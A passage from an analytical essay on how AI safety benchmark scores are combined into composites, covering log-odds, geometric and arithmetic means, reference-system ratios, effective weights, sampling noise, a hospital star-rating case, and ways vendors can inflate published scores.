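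Log-odds are more useful for comparing how much an attack weakens different models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates, texts written to get around a model's refusals. The failure rate rose from 11.8 to 70.8 per cent for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 1.8 to 12.6 per cent for its much larger relative Qwen2.5-72B. In percentage points, the small model's increase was more than five times as large, mostly because its rate started higher. Ratios don't solve this, because a rate that starts at 11.8 per cent cannot rise more than 8.5-fold. In log-odds, the increases were 2.90 for the small model and 2.06 for the large one. Across all 12 models, the increases ranged from 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds and from 7.6 to 59 in percentage points.

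However, log-odds are very sensitive to small errors in safe rates near 100 per cent. In Pal's data, the small models' average increase was 0.33 larger than the large models' on the log-odds scale. If the judge caught 90 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe ones, as Pal assumed for illustration, the corrected difference would be 0.03. If it wrongly flagged more than about 1.8 per cent of safe responses, the lowest failure rates on plain requests could consist entirely of these false flags. In the running example, if Model A's true safe rate on harmful requests were 0.99 instead of 0.98, its average log-odds would rise by 0.23, whereas a one-point error on prompt injection would change the average by only 0.01.

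A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the rating body also needs a correction. A common one adds half a response to both the safe and the unsafe count. A perfect score then has log-odds of 3.8 on a test with 22 prompts and 7.6 on one with 1,000, so vendors have a reason to prefer long tests in the categories they find easy.

### Which changes of scale preserve a ranking

The standard argument for the geometric mean comes from tests of computer speed, where engineers often divide each machine's running time by that of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and that the geometric mean avoids them. For example, suppose machine X runs two programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and machine Y runs them in 10 seconds and 100 seconds. With X as the reference,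 Y's relative times are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean of 5.05 makes Y look five times slower. Using Y as the reference makes X look five times slower instead, while the geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

This works because dividing by a reference multiplies all the results on a program by the same constant. Similarly, if a rating body multiplies every model's safety score in one category by a positive constant c, each model's geometric mean changes by the same factor, c^w, where w is the category's weight. Neither the ranking nor the ratio between any two models changes, provided all scores are above zero. For the other power means, with exponent p ≠ 0, a category score x contributes w × c^p × x^p instead of w × x^p, which affects the ranking in the same way as changing the category's weight from w to w × c^p. In an arithmetic mean, where p = 1, multiplying a category's scores by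 ten therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by ten.

Economists who build environmental indices have studied the problem more generally. Ebert and Welsch (2003) warned in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* that many indicators in use can give contradictory assessments of the same environment. In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) applied social choice theory, the study of how to combine several rankings or preferences into one. Welsch gives an example based on their joint work in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution in the Netherlands fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean of the two figures fell from 258 to 255, which suggests an improvement. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth as large,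 its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the arithmetic mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit, from 253.5 to 249.0 or from 801.6 to 787.4.

The result does not extend to other changes of scale. Subtracting every rate from one can reverse a ranking, as Models A and B show, and so can adding a constant to every score in a category. A rating body can also reverse a ranking by adding prompts, without changing the formula. If it added 14 easy injection prompts that both models pass, A's safe rate would become 34 out of 64 and B's 49 out of 64. A would then lead by 0.777 to 0.775, although neither model had changed. If the rating body instead added 14 prompts that both models fail, the two rates would shrink by the same factor and B would keep its lead. If the score uses failure rates, adding prompts that every model fails can change the geometric ranking, but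 adding prompts that every model passes cannot. When safe rates are used, A's vendor would benefit from making the reasonable-sounding request for a broader injection test that includes many simple attacks.

The argument from units for using the geometric mean is weaker when applied to safety scores. The geometric mean keeps a ranking from depending on arbitrary units, such as kilotons or pounds, but a safe rate has no arbitrary unit because it is a share of prompts, from zero to one. The arbitrary choices in a safety test are whether to report safe or unsafe rates and how difficult to make the prompts, and the geometric mean is sensitive to both.

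A sum is sometimes right where the geometric mean is wrong. Machine X needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs once and machine Y needs 110, yet their geometric means are equal. Critics of Fleming and Wallace objected that someone waiting for a computer cares about the total time. Welsch makes a similar exception for pollutants with a known common effect. A kiloton of nitrogen feeds algae about a tenth as much as a kiloton of phosphorus, so an index can add them with weights of 1 and 10, and adjust the weights if the units change. If a rating body knew how much harm an average failure in each category caused, and how often each kind of request occurred, it could add up the expected harm in the same way. Without that knowledge, it cannot claim that its weighted sum measures harm, and switching to a geometric mean would not supply the missing knowledge.

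### Scores relative to the group

Min-max scaling is meant to remove differences in base rate. It subtracts the lowest score in each category, then divides by the range. The division does not affect a ranking by geometric mean, but the subtraction does, and it gives the lowest-scoring model in each category a zero. If Models A and B are the only two in the group, A gets 1, 1 and 0 and B gets 0, 0 and 1, so both composites are zero.

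Adding a third model produces usable numbers but lets that model decide the winner:

| Safe rates of the third model (harmful requests, privacy, prompt injection) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The third model comes last in both cases, with a composite of zero. In the first case, it scores very low on prompt injection, which raises A's scaled result in that category to 0.50. In the second, A is only slightly above the lowest score, so its scaled result is 0.14. A's vendor could raise A's score by entering an old model that fails almost every injection test.

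Pal published a composite of this kind in an appendix, for readers who want a single number. It is the geometric mean of four sub-scores, each scaled by min-max across the 12 models:

- the failure rate on requests inside jailbreak templates
- the share of replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied
- the increase in the failure rate caused by the templates
- the gap between the failure rates on cybercrime and on requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

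Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, scored 100 because it was the best of the 12 on all four, though it still gave harmful answers to 9.4 per cent of the requests in templates. Qwen2.5-0.5B was the worst on all four and scored 0. Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, scored about 20. If Pal had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B would have had the highest failure rate, and its composite would have dropped from about 20 to 0.

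The increase caused by the templates also adds almost no information beyond the failure rate. The two have a correlation of 0.996, because failure rates on plain requests were so low that subtracting them changed little. Half of the composite's stated weight therefore goes to nearly the same measurement. Pal points out this double counting and the built-in values of 0 and 100, and describes the composite as a profile of each model, not a calibrated measure. That description is fair, but a table of the four original figures would give the same profile without the distortion.

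Standardisation, another common method, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Models below the average get negative scores, so a geometric mean is impossible. Welsch notes that averages, standard deviations and extreme values can all change as new observations arrive, which makes indices based on them unsuitable for comparisons over time. Fixed bounds avoid this problem, and he cites a pollution index whose bounds are 50 and 500 per cent of the US air quality standards. Someone still has to choose the bounds, and the dispute over the Human Development Index showed how much the choice can matter. If a rating body only wants a maximum of 1 in each category, it can divide by the best score and subtract nothing. The ranking of Models A and B by geometric mean would then be the same in any group.

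### AILuminate's reference system

AILuminate's grades depend on a ratio. Ghosh and colleagues divide a system's percentage of unsafe responses, S, by that of the reference system:

S* = S of the system / S of the reference

Ratios of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 separate the grades Poor, Fair, Good and Very Good, and a ratio of exactly 0.5 counts as Very Good. Excellent, the only absolute grade, requires an unsafe share of no more than 0.1 per cent. Because the formula uses failure rates, it gives full credit for improvements near a perfect score. For example, cutting failures from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent reduces the ratio to a tenth of its previous value.

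Each hazard grade uses only the responses to prompts in that category and that category's own reference rate, so it allows for differences in base rate. The overall grade is based on one percentage calculated from the pooled responses in all the categories, not on an average of the hazard grades. The table grades Model B by this method, with Model A as the reference, and adds a line for an equally weighted average.

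| Responses | Model A: unsafe (%) | Model B: unsafe (%) | Ratio | Grade for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | Poor |
| Privacy | 10.0 | 24.0 | 2.4 | Fair |
| Prompt injection | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0.5 | Very Good |
| All responses pooled | 5.6 | 21.0 | 3.8 | Poor |
| Average of the three categories | 24.0 | 24.7 | 1.03 | Good |

B is Poor when the responses are pooled and Good when the three categories count equally, because 1,000 of the 1,250 prompts are harmful requests. Using the same number of prompts in every category would remove this difference, but categories with high failure rates would still dominate the total. Suppose two hazards have equally many prompts, and the reference fails on 0.5 per cent of the weapons prompts and 6 per cent of the specialised advice prompts. A system that fails on 2 per cent of the weapons prompts and 3 per cent of the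 advice prompts gets a Poor on weapons and a Very Good on advice. Its pooled failure rate is 2.5 per cent, compared with 3.25 per cent for the reference, so it gets a Good overall and the Poor on weapons appears only in the hazard grades.

Dividing by a reference only partly corrects for errors by the automatic judge. AILuminate's judge is deliberately cautious and flags many safe responses as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues say that the reference system has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. That would be true if the judge multiplied every system's failure rate by the same factor, but wrongly flagged responses are closer to a constant added to each rate, which penalises the safest systems most. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe responses, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent appears to have a rate of 2.5 per cent, and a reference with a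 true rate of 2 per cent appears to have one of 4 per cent. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the system's grade falls from Very Good to Good.

MLCommons has kept the ratio and the thresholds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use them to grade eight open-weight models, each tested with plain harmful prompts and with the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The reference is the second-best "accessible" system. This is close to the original rule, which took the higher failure rate of the two best accessible systems. The size limit for accessible systems has risen, however, from just under 15 billion parameters to 31 billion. (The jailbreak benchmark nevertheless lists Gemma 4 31B among the larger models.)

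Maple and colleagues choose the reference by its results on the plain prompts and keep it for the jailbreaks, so that the two grades are comparable. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.1 per cent on plain prompts to 18.7 per cent under attack. If they had remeasured the reference's rate under attack, a system whose failures doubled could have kept its grade if the reference's failures doubled too. With a fixed reference rate, the ratio of the system's unsafe rate to the reference's doubles, and its grade can fall.

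Even a fixed reference depends on which systems MLCommons includes, and only three of the eight were accessible. If a small model safer than any of them joined, the current safest would become the reference, and the other systems' ratios would rise even though their behaviour had not changed. Google has both a small and a large model in the benchmark, so it could lower its large model's grade by releasing a safer small one.

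## Categories that vary by different amounts

Safety test results vary because models differ in how safely they behave and because each model's result depends on which prompts the tester happened to pick (*sampling noise*). The categories where models' behavior differs most have the most influence on a ranking, which becomes less reliable as sampling noise increases.

### Stated weight and effective weight

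Suppose a rating body tests 30 models on harmful requests, privacy and prompt injection, and gives each category a weight of one third. The models' safe rates have a standard deviation of 2 points on harmful requests, 5 on privacy and 20 on prompt injection, and results in one category are unrelated to results in the others. Each category's share of the variance in the arithmetic composite is then

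share = w²σ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²)

where σ is the standard deviation. The equal weights cancel, so the shares are 1 per cent for harmful requests, 6 per cent for privacy and 93 per cent for prompt injection. The published formula treats the three categories equally, but the ranking is practically a ranking by prompt injection. If all the models had the same safe rate on harmful requests, that category would add the same amount to every composite and could not affect the ranking at all.

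Spreads in real test results differ almost as much. Among the 20 models Contreras tested, safe rates ranged over 91 points on sexually explicit content but only 23 on misinformation. In an equally weighted average of his ten categories, sexually explicit content could separate two models by up to 9.1 points and misinformation by at most 2.3.

In a geometric mean, a category's influence depends on the spread of the logarithms of its scores, which is roughly the standard deviation divided by the category's average. A standard deviation of 0.10 gives a log spread of 0.11 around an average of 0.90, and 0.25 around an average of 0.40. The category with the lower average would contribute five times as much variance to the log composite, although both would contribute equally to the variance of an arithmetic mean.

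These formulas assume unrelated categories. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a measure of effective weight that also works when categories are correlated. They call it the *main effect*:

S = variance of E(y | x) / variance of y

Here y is the composite, x is one category's score, and E(y | x) is the average composite among models with that score. S, the main effect, is the fraction by which the composite's variance would be expected to fall if the category's score could be held fixed. If x and y are linearly related, S is the square of their correlation. S is never negative, but its values across categories can add up to more than 1 because correlated categories share their influence. An older measure from psychometrics divides the covariance between a category's weighted score and the composite by the variance of the composite. Its values add up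 to 1 across categories, though some can be negative.

In the paper's main example, a university dean averages scores for research, teaching and administration, giving each equal weight. If research scores have seven times the variance of the other two and all three are uncorrelated, research has a main effect of 0.78 and the others 0.11 each. (The preprint gives 0.016 for the others, but its own formula gives one ninth, or 0.11.) The dean could standardise the scores to give all three the same variance. If teaching and administration then had a correlation of 0.7, each would have a main effect of 0.66, against 0.23 for research. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research in an index that weights them equally.

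Paruolo and colleagues found an even larger gap in the Sustainable Society Index, which ranked 151 countries. Its designers gave two of its five components, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", the same weight of two sevenths. Holding the first fixed would reduce the index's variance by 67 per cent, but holding the second fixed would reduce it by only 9 per cent. This happened because countries that did well on some components tended to do badly on others. To give both components their intended importance, the designers would have needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41. For the other four arithmetic indices in the study, no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance.

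A gap between stated and effective weights can be justified. In an arithmetic mean, the stated weights determine how many points in one category offset a point in another, and a rating body may have good reasons to value a point equally in every category. In the example with 30 models, equalising the effective weights would require stated weights of 0.67 for harmful requests, 0.27 for privacy and 0.07 for prompt injection, so one point on harmful requests would offset ten on prompt injection. Model A would then beat Model B by 0.920 to 0.783, mainly because models tend to score alike in the category where A is strong. A rating body should not change its stated weights just to even out the variance. It should publish the effective weights beside the stated ones, so that readers don't mistake a ranking by prompt injection for a ranking by overall safety.

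### Counting the same thing several times

Correlated tests raise each other's effective weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use eight benchmarks, five of which test refusal. Suppose those five have correlations of 0.8 with one another, the other three are uncorrelated with any other test, and all eight have the same variance and weight. Each refusal test would then have a main effect of 0.74, and each of the others 0.04. Refusal would have 63 per cent of the stated weight but account for 88 per cent of the composite score's variance. In Pal's composite, an extreme case of the same problem, two of the four parts had a correlation of 0.996.

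The obvious remedy is to average the similar tests first and treat the result as one category. In this example, refusal would then account for 22 per cent of the variance, slightly less than each of the other three. The rating body still has to judge whether the tests measure the same thing, because two refusal tests can be highly correlated across today's models but cover different harms, such as fraud and bomb-making, which a future model might not handle equally well.

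When every category is strongly correlated with every other, the weights hardly matter. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11 to 33 per cent, but Paruolo and colleagues found main effects between 0.77 and 0.84 for all four. They called such weights "little more than cosmetic". They also found the three components of the 2010 version well balanced, with main effects of 0.84 to 0.90. An arithmetic mean of the same components would have been balanced too, so the switch to the geometric mean did not cause the balance.

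Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose a rating body gives equal weight to a test of answering harmless requests, a test of refusing harmful ones and an unrelated privacy test, all with the same variance. If the first two had a correlation of −0.7, close to what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, they would largely cancel each other out. Each would have a main effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.63 for privacy. Some of this cancellation is desirable, since a model should not gain by refusing everything. But the combined score would mostly reflect privacy, which may surprise the rating body.

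### Weights from a list of risks

The stated weights can also cause double counting. The AI security company Enkrypt AI publishes an "OWASP Score" on its *LLM Safety Leaderboard* that combines five tests: bias, harmful requests, toxicity, insecure code, and requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Enkrypt AI gives the top risk, prompt injection, a weight of 10, the next a weight of 9, and so on down to 1. It then matches each test to one or more risks and adds up the weights.

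| Test | Matching risks and their weights | Total weight | Share of score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Prompt injection 10, improper output handling 6, misinformation 2 | 18 | 27.7 |
| Bias | Prompt injection 10, data and model poisoning 7 | 17 | 26.2 |
| Harmful requests | Prompt injection 10 | 10 | 15.4 |
| Toxicity | Prompt injection 10 | 10 | 15.4 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Prompt injection 10 | 10 | 15.4 |

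Each test's share is its points divided by the total of 65. Enkrypt AI regards all five tests as forms of prompt injection, so that risk adds 10 points to each, or 50 of the 65. Their points differ only because of the other risks they match. Bias counts 1.7 times as much as weapons because Enkrypt AI treats bias as a sign of a problem with the training data and so adds the weight for data poisoning. That link is weak because a model can learn bias from ordinary text that nobody has tampered with. Six of the ten risks, including those ranked second and third, match none of the tests, so they don't affect the score.

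The ranked list doesn't justify the numbers either, because ranking prompt injection first and unbounded consumption last doesn't imply that the first is ten times as important. A model that failed 40 per cent of the weapons tests and no other tests would have an OWASP risk score of 6.2, while one that failed 40 per cent of the insecure code tests and no others would have a score of 11.1, so the model that helps with weapons would look considerably safer. On the same leaderboard's "NIST Risk Score", a plain average of the same five tests, both would get 8. Enkrypt AI's documentation describes another composite, an unweighted average of four categories, none of which is weapons.

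### Sampling noise

Part of the spread between models is noise, and a formula based on observed spread gives weight to that noise too. In Contreras's privacy and impersonation category, for example, the 20 models' safe rates ranged over 36 points. If every model had the category's average safe rate and answered each of the 22 prompts independently, chance alone would produce a range of about 34 points. Prompts of unequal difficulty would reduce that figure, so some of the differences may be real, but a ranking on this category alone would mean little. For sexually explicit content, the actual range was 91 points and chance would produce about 38, so most of that spread must be real.

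To see how noise affects a composite, start with one category. If a model has a true safe rate p and answers n prompts independently, the variance of its observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. The geometric mean uses the logarithm of the rate. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so a small error in the rate produces an error 1/p times as large in the logarithm, and its variance is 1/p² times as large. Multiplying gives

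variance of the log rate ≈ (1 − p) / (np)

A low safe rate and a small test both increase this variance, and in the running example the prompt injection test combines them.

| Category | Prompts | Model A: variance of log rate | Model B: variance of log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 |
| Privacy | 200 | 0.00056 | 0.00158 |
| Prompt injection | 50 | 0.03000 | 0.00857 |
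| Total | 1,250 | 0.03058 | 0.01040 |

Prompt injection accounts for 98 per cent of the summed variance of Model A's log rates. The log of the composite is the weighted sum of the log rates, so its variance is the sum of each log rate's variance times the square of its weight. With weights of one third, that is 0.03058 divided by 9, or 0.0034, which gives the log composite a standard error of 0.058. Multiplying by A's composite of 0.707 gives a standard error of 0.041 for the composite itself, compared with 0.024 under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is noisier because a one-point change in the prompt injection score changes A's composite by 0.59 points instead of 0.33.

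Model B's standard error under the geometric mean is 0.026. B leads A by 0.046, and the standard error of that difference is 0.048, so the lead is only about 0.9 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe by this measure, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. A's lead under the arithmetic mean is only 0.2 standard errors, so the data cannot establish either ranking.

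These comparisons treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, their sampling errors partly cancel in the comparison. Even if their failures overlapped as much as the counts in the example allow, B's lead would be only 1.2 standard errors. A rating body that keeps the individual responses can calculate the actual overlap.

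Related prompts can also make the noise larger than the formula gives. Suppose the 50 injection prompts are 10 attacks in five versions each, and results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The variance in that category triples, and the standard error of A's geometric mean rises from 0.041 to 0.071. Judge errors are a separate problem, because adding prompts doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

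Adding prompts in the wrong category barely makes the comparison more precise. With 10,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, B's lead would still be 0.9 standard errors. If the tester spread the same 1,250 prompts evenly across the three categories and the safe rates stayed the same, A's standard error would fall to 0.015 and B's lead would grow to 2.4 standard errors. A rating body that uses the geometric mean should put most of its prompts where it expects low safe rates. Publishing the standard error and treating models as tied when they differ by less than about two standard errors would stop vendors from advertising leads that chance could explain. Without that rule, a vendor can exploit noise by testing several versions of a model and reporting the highest score, and a developer can waste effort on changes that only appeared to help.

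### Zeros from small samples

With a geometric mean, a zero in one category makes the composite zero, even if the zero is bad luck. A model with a true safe rate of 0.05 on prompt injection has a 7.7 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of failing all 50 prompts. With Model A's results in the other two categories, its geometric mean should be 0.353, but it gets zero if it fails every prompt and 0.26 if it gives one safe response. Using 90 prompts would reduce the chance of a false zero to 1 per cent.

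The variance formula fails here because it divides by the observed rate, which is zero. It is also unreliable whenever the expected number of safe responses is below about five. A better summary of 0 out of 50 is a range for the true safe rate, from 0 to 5.8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

With the half-response correction used for log-odds, the safe rate becomes 0.5 out of 51 and the composite 0.205. But a model that fails 200 prompts out of 200 gets 0.5 out of 201 and a composite of 0.130, so a vendor that expects to fail completely would prefer the shorter test. The correction avoids a composite of zero, but the result doesn't show whether the model almost always fails or failed every prompt by chance.

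### How a statistical model changed hospital ratings

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older people, has rated hospitals from one to five stars since July 2016. Its experience is a warning against deriving weights from the data. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), by YNHHSC/CORE, a Yale research centre that works for CMS, describes the original method, in which CMS sorted 57 measures into seven groups. Mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience each had 22 per cent of the weight, and the other three groups had 4 per cent each.

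CMS fixed these group weights in advance but used a *latent variable model* to set the weights within each group. The model assumes that a hidden level of quality influences all the measures in a group. It gives each measure a *loading*, which determines how much the measure counts. Loadings are higher for measures that correlate more strongly with the others or cover more patients. CMS re-estimated the loadings for every release.

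The safety group had eight measures. One, PSI-90, was a composite of ten complications, such as falls and pressure ulcers. Another counted complications after hip and knee replacements, and the other six counted infections. In the early releases, PSI-90 had a loading above 0.90, and no other measure had a loading above 0.20. Healthcare Economist's *A critique of hospital star ratings* (2021) quotes a critique that put PSI-90's share of the group's result at up to 90 per cent.

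In May 2018, CMS sent hospitals a preview of the ratings it planned to publish in July. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago was to fall from five stars to three, even though its data had improved in many areas, according to Chicago Booth. Rush analysed the formula and found that complications after hip and knee replacements now made up 98 per cent of the safety group, according to *Rush University Medical Center* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article places this shift in the December 2017 release, but it more likely came with the preview, because YNHHSC/CORE found an unusually low correlation between the safety scores of December 2017 and July 2018. An American Hospital Association official told HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, that some hospitals had lost two or more stars though their data had not changed.

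CMS had not changed the rating formula, but it had updated PSI-90 with a new coding system, new weights for the ten complications and data from a period that did not overlap with the old one. In YNHHSC/CORE's calculations, 152 of 3,630 hospitals (4.2 per cent) moved by two stars or more between December 2017 and July 2018, compared with 1.9 per cent in the previous update. Slightly more of them rose than fell. On 12 June, CMS postponed the release and left the December ratings in place (AAMC, 2018). A spokesperson told Hospital Peer Review that Rush's analysis was "inaccurate" and that nobody had demonstrated a miscalculation (*Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated*).

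The method was fragile, though CMS may well have been right that its arithmetic was correct. *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance* (Adelman, 2020) showed that when measures are weakly correlated, the model can effectively ignore some of them and is subject to "knife-edge" instability. Because the measures share no strong common factor, the model can put most of the weight on one of them, and a small change in the data can make it switch to another. Suppose a hospital is two standard deviations better than average on PSI-90 and average on hip and knee complications. If PSI-90 has a weight of 90 per cent and complications 10 per cent, the hospital scores 1.8. If it then improves by 0.1 on both measures but the weights switch to 2 and 98 per cent, its score drops to 0.14.

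The safety group was vulnerable to this. Statisticians can check for a single common factor by dividing the variation explained by the strongest factor by the variation explained by the second strongest. CMS looked for a ratio above 3, and the ratio was 9.6 for mortality but only 2.3 for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor also fits AI safety benchmarks poorly, so a rating body that used such a model to weight its categories could have similar problems.

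CMS first tried to repair the model. For February 2019 it arranged to drop any measure with a significantly negative loading, and it changed the patient numbers used for the infection measures. PSI-90 still had a loading of 0.90. YNHHSC/CORE then tested other ways of allowing for sample size on the same data:

| Safety measure | By number of patients or days (method in use) | By width of confidence interval | By logarithm of patients or days | No allowance |
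|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In the table, a technical decision about sample size changed the loading of PSI-90 from 0.90 to 0.17 or less, although the hospitals were the same. This makes it hard to believe that PSI-90 dominated because hospitals differed most on it, a possibility Healthcare Economist raises in arguing that the dominance need not be wrong. The method based on confidence intervals fitted the data best, and most of the outside experts who advised on the ratings preferred it.

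CMS eventually abandoned the model. Its *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2020) announced that from 2021 each group score would be a simple average of the group's measures, so that hospitals could better anticipate their ratings. AAMC (2021) says CMS dropped the old method because it was difficult and its loadings were unpredictable. CMS also merged the three small groups into one and standardised the group scores so that they have equal variance before they are weighted. According to *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* (2021), the merged group has 12 per cent of the weight and the other four still have 22 per cent each.

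Equal weights within a group are easy to understand, but someone still has to decide what should count. Six of the eight safety measures in 2018 were for infections, so equal weights would make infections three quarters of the safety score. The weights also depend on how many measures a hospital reports. Hip and knee complications make up an eighth of the safety score for a hospital with results for all eight measures, but a quarter for a hospital with results for only those complications and three other measures.

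## What a vendor gains by choosing categories, weights or model versions

Model A handles only 40 per cent of the prompt injection tests safely, but its vendor can raise the published score without improving that result. The vendor can leave out the prompt injection category, press for weights that favour the model, or test several versions and publish the best result. It can also look for a rating body whose formula gives the model a higher score. The running example shows roughly how much each choice raises the score.

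### Leaving out a category

Suppose a vendor drops a category with weight w and score x, and the remaining weights are scaled up until they sum to 1 again. Call the old composite M and the new one M′. The old composite was an average of the dropped category and all the others, so M = wx + (1 − w)M′. Solving for M′ and subtracting M gives

gain = w / (1 − w) × (M − x)

The vendor gains whenever the dropped category scores below the composite. For Model A, w is a third, so the first factor is 0.5. The prompt injection score is 0.36 below the arithmetic composite of 0.760, so dropping it adds 0.18 and raises the composite to 0.940. The same formula holds for the geometric mean if M and x are replaced by their logarithms, and Model A's geometric composite rises from 0.707 to 0.939.

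| Mean | Model A: all three categories | Model A: without prompt injection | Gain for A (points) | Gain for B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.760 | 0.940 | 18 | 3 |
| Geometric | 0.707 | 0.939 | 23 | 3 |
| Harmonic | 0.648 | 0.938 | 29 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 50 | 6 |

A scoring rule that lowers the score more for a weak category also gives vendors more to gain by leaving that category out. A rating body might adopt the geometric mean to penalize A's poor result on prompt injection more heavily. If it also lets vendors choose their categories, A gains 23 points by leaving that result out, instead of 18. Without that category, A's score is nearly the same under either mean, because its other two safe rates are close together.

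Dropping the worst category sometimes raises the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. A model with safe rates of 1, 0.30 and 0.29 would gain 12 points under the arithmetic mean by dropping the lowest, but only 10 under the geometric mean, because the other weak category would still lower the composite. The geometric mean gives the larger gain to models with one bad category and good results elsewhere.

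Having more categories reduces the gain from dropping any one of them. With ten equal weights, the factor w / (1 − w) is only 1/9. A model with the average safe rate in each of Contreras's ten categories would gain 5.4 points under the arithmetic mean by leaving out privacy and impersonation, and 8.5 under the geometric mean. But a vendor can drop more than one category. After the first omission raises Model A's composite to 0.94, its privacy score of 0.90 is also below the composite, and dropping privacy too raises the composite to 0.98. If nothing limits the omissions, every vendor ends up reporting only its best category. Readers may draw conclusions from the missing categories, as the next section discusses.

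Some benchmarks, such as AgentCanary, rescale the weights automatically. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models find security flaws in computer code. It scores each model on up to 35 measures and removes the weight of any measure that lacks data. Four of the models had no cost data, so their scores left out cost per task. This probably didn't raise their scores, because the other eight models were all cheap enough to score between 0.78 and 0.99 on that measure. If Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had scored in the same range, its rating for heads of engineering would have been between 76.5 and 78.9 instead of 76.3. The researchers ran the tests themselves, so no vendor chose which data was missing.

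### Choosing the weights

A vendor can gain from a smaller change too. If a category's weight rises by d and the other weights shrink in proportion, the arithmetic composite changes by

change = d × (x − M) / (1 − w)

Dropping the category means setting d = −w. If A's vendor persuaded the rating body to cut the weight of prompt injection from 33 to 23 per cent, A's arithmetic composite would rise by 5.4 points. Under the geometric mean, A would rise from 0.707 to 0.770 and B only from 0.752 to 0.760, so A would take the lead. With the other two categories weighted equally, A leads whenever prompt injection has less than about 25 per cent of the weight. Nobody could easily prove that the right weight is 33 per cent rather than 23.

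If vendors could set the weights freely, each would put all the weight on its best category, so A would claim a score of 0.98 and B 0.80. A rating body might instead require each weight to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows the geometric means under that rule.

| Weights (harmful requests, privacy, prompt injection) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.707 | 0.752 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
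| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.563 | 0.731 |

Both models do best on harmful requests, so both vendors would maximize their scores by putting a weight of 0.6 on that category and 0.2 on each of the others. These weights reverse the ranking that equal weights give, even though every category gets at least a fifth of the weight. B's vendor would be better off arguing that both models should be scored with 0.6 on prompt injection. Its score would be four points lower, but it would lead A by 17 points, and buyers who compare models care about the lead.

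Some economists deliberately let each country or organisation use its most favourable weights, in what they call a *benefit of the doubt* index. When comparing countries, the usual version divides a country's composite score by the highest composite that any country gets with the same weights. It does this for every possible set of weights and keeps the country's best ratio. Countries that put their money into different services, such as schools or hospitals, can then each get credit for what they funded.

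The method makes sense when people reasonably disagree about priorities and nobody has the authority to decide. It also makes a low score hard to dismiss. Suppose Model C had safe rates of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.65, so that B beat it in every category. C's index would be 0.96 at most, and its vendor could not blame the weights, because no other weights would give C a higher index.

A high score means much less when the weights can differ for each model. Model A gets a perfect 1 if all the weight is on harmful requests, and Model B gets a perfect 1 if it is all on prompt injection. The two models tie, and A's score doesn't reflect the 30 injection attacks that succeeded against it. Minimum weights would reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose them, which brings back the disagreement that the method was meant to avoid.

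I think the argument from priorities is also weaker for AI safety than for national policy. A government that favours schools over hospitals can claim to speak for its citizens. But a vendor that gives privacy a low weight is setting priorities for the people whose data might leak, and they did not choose the vendor to do that.

### Weights for different buyers

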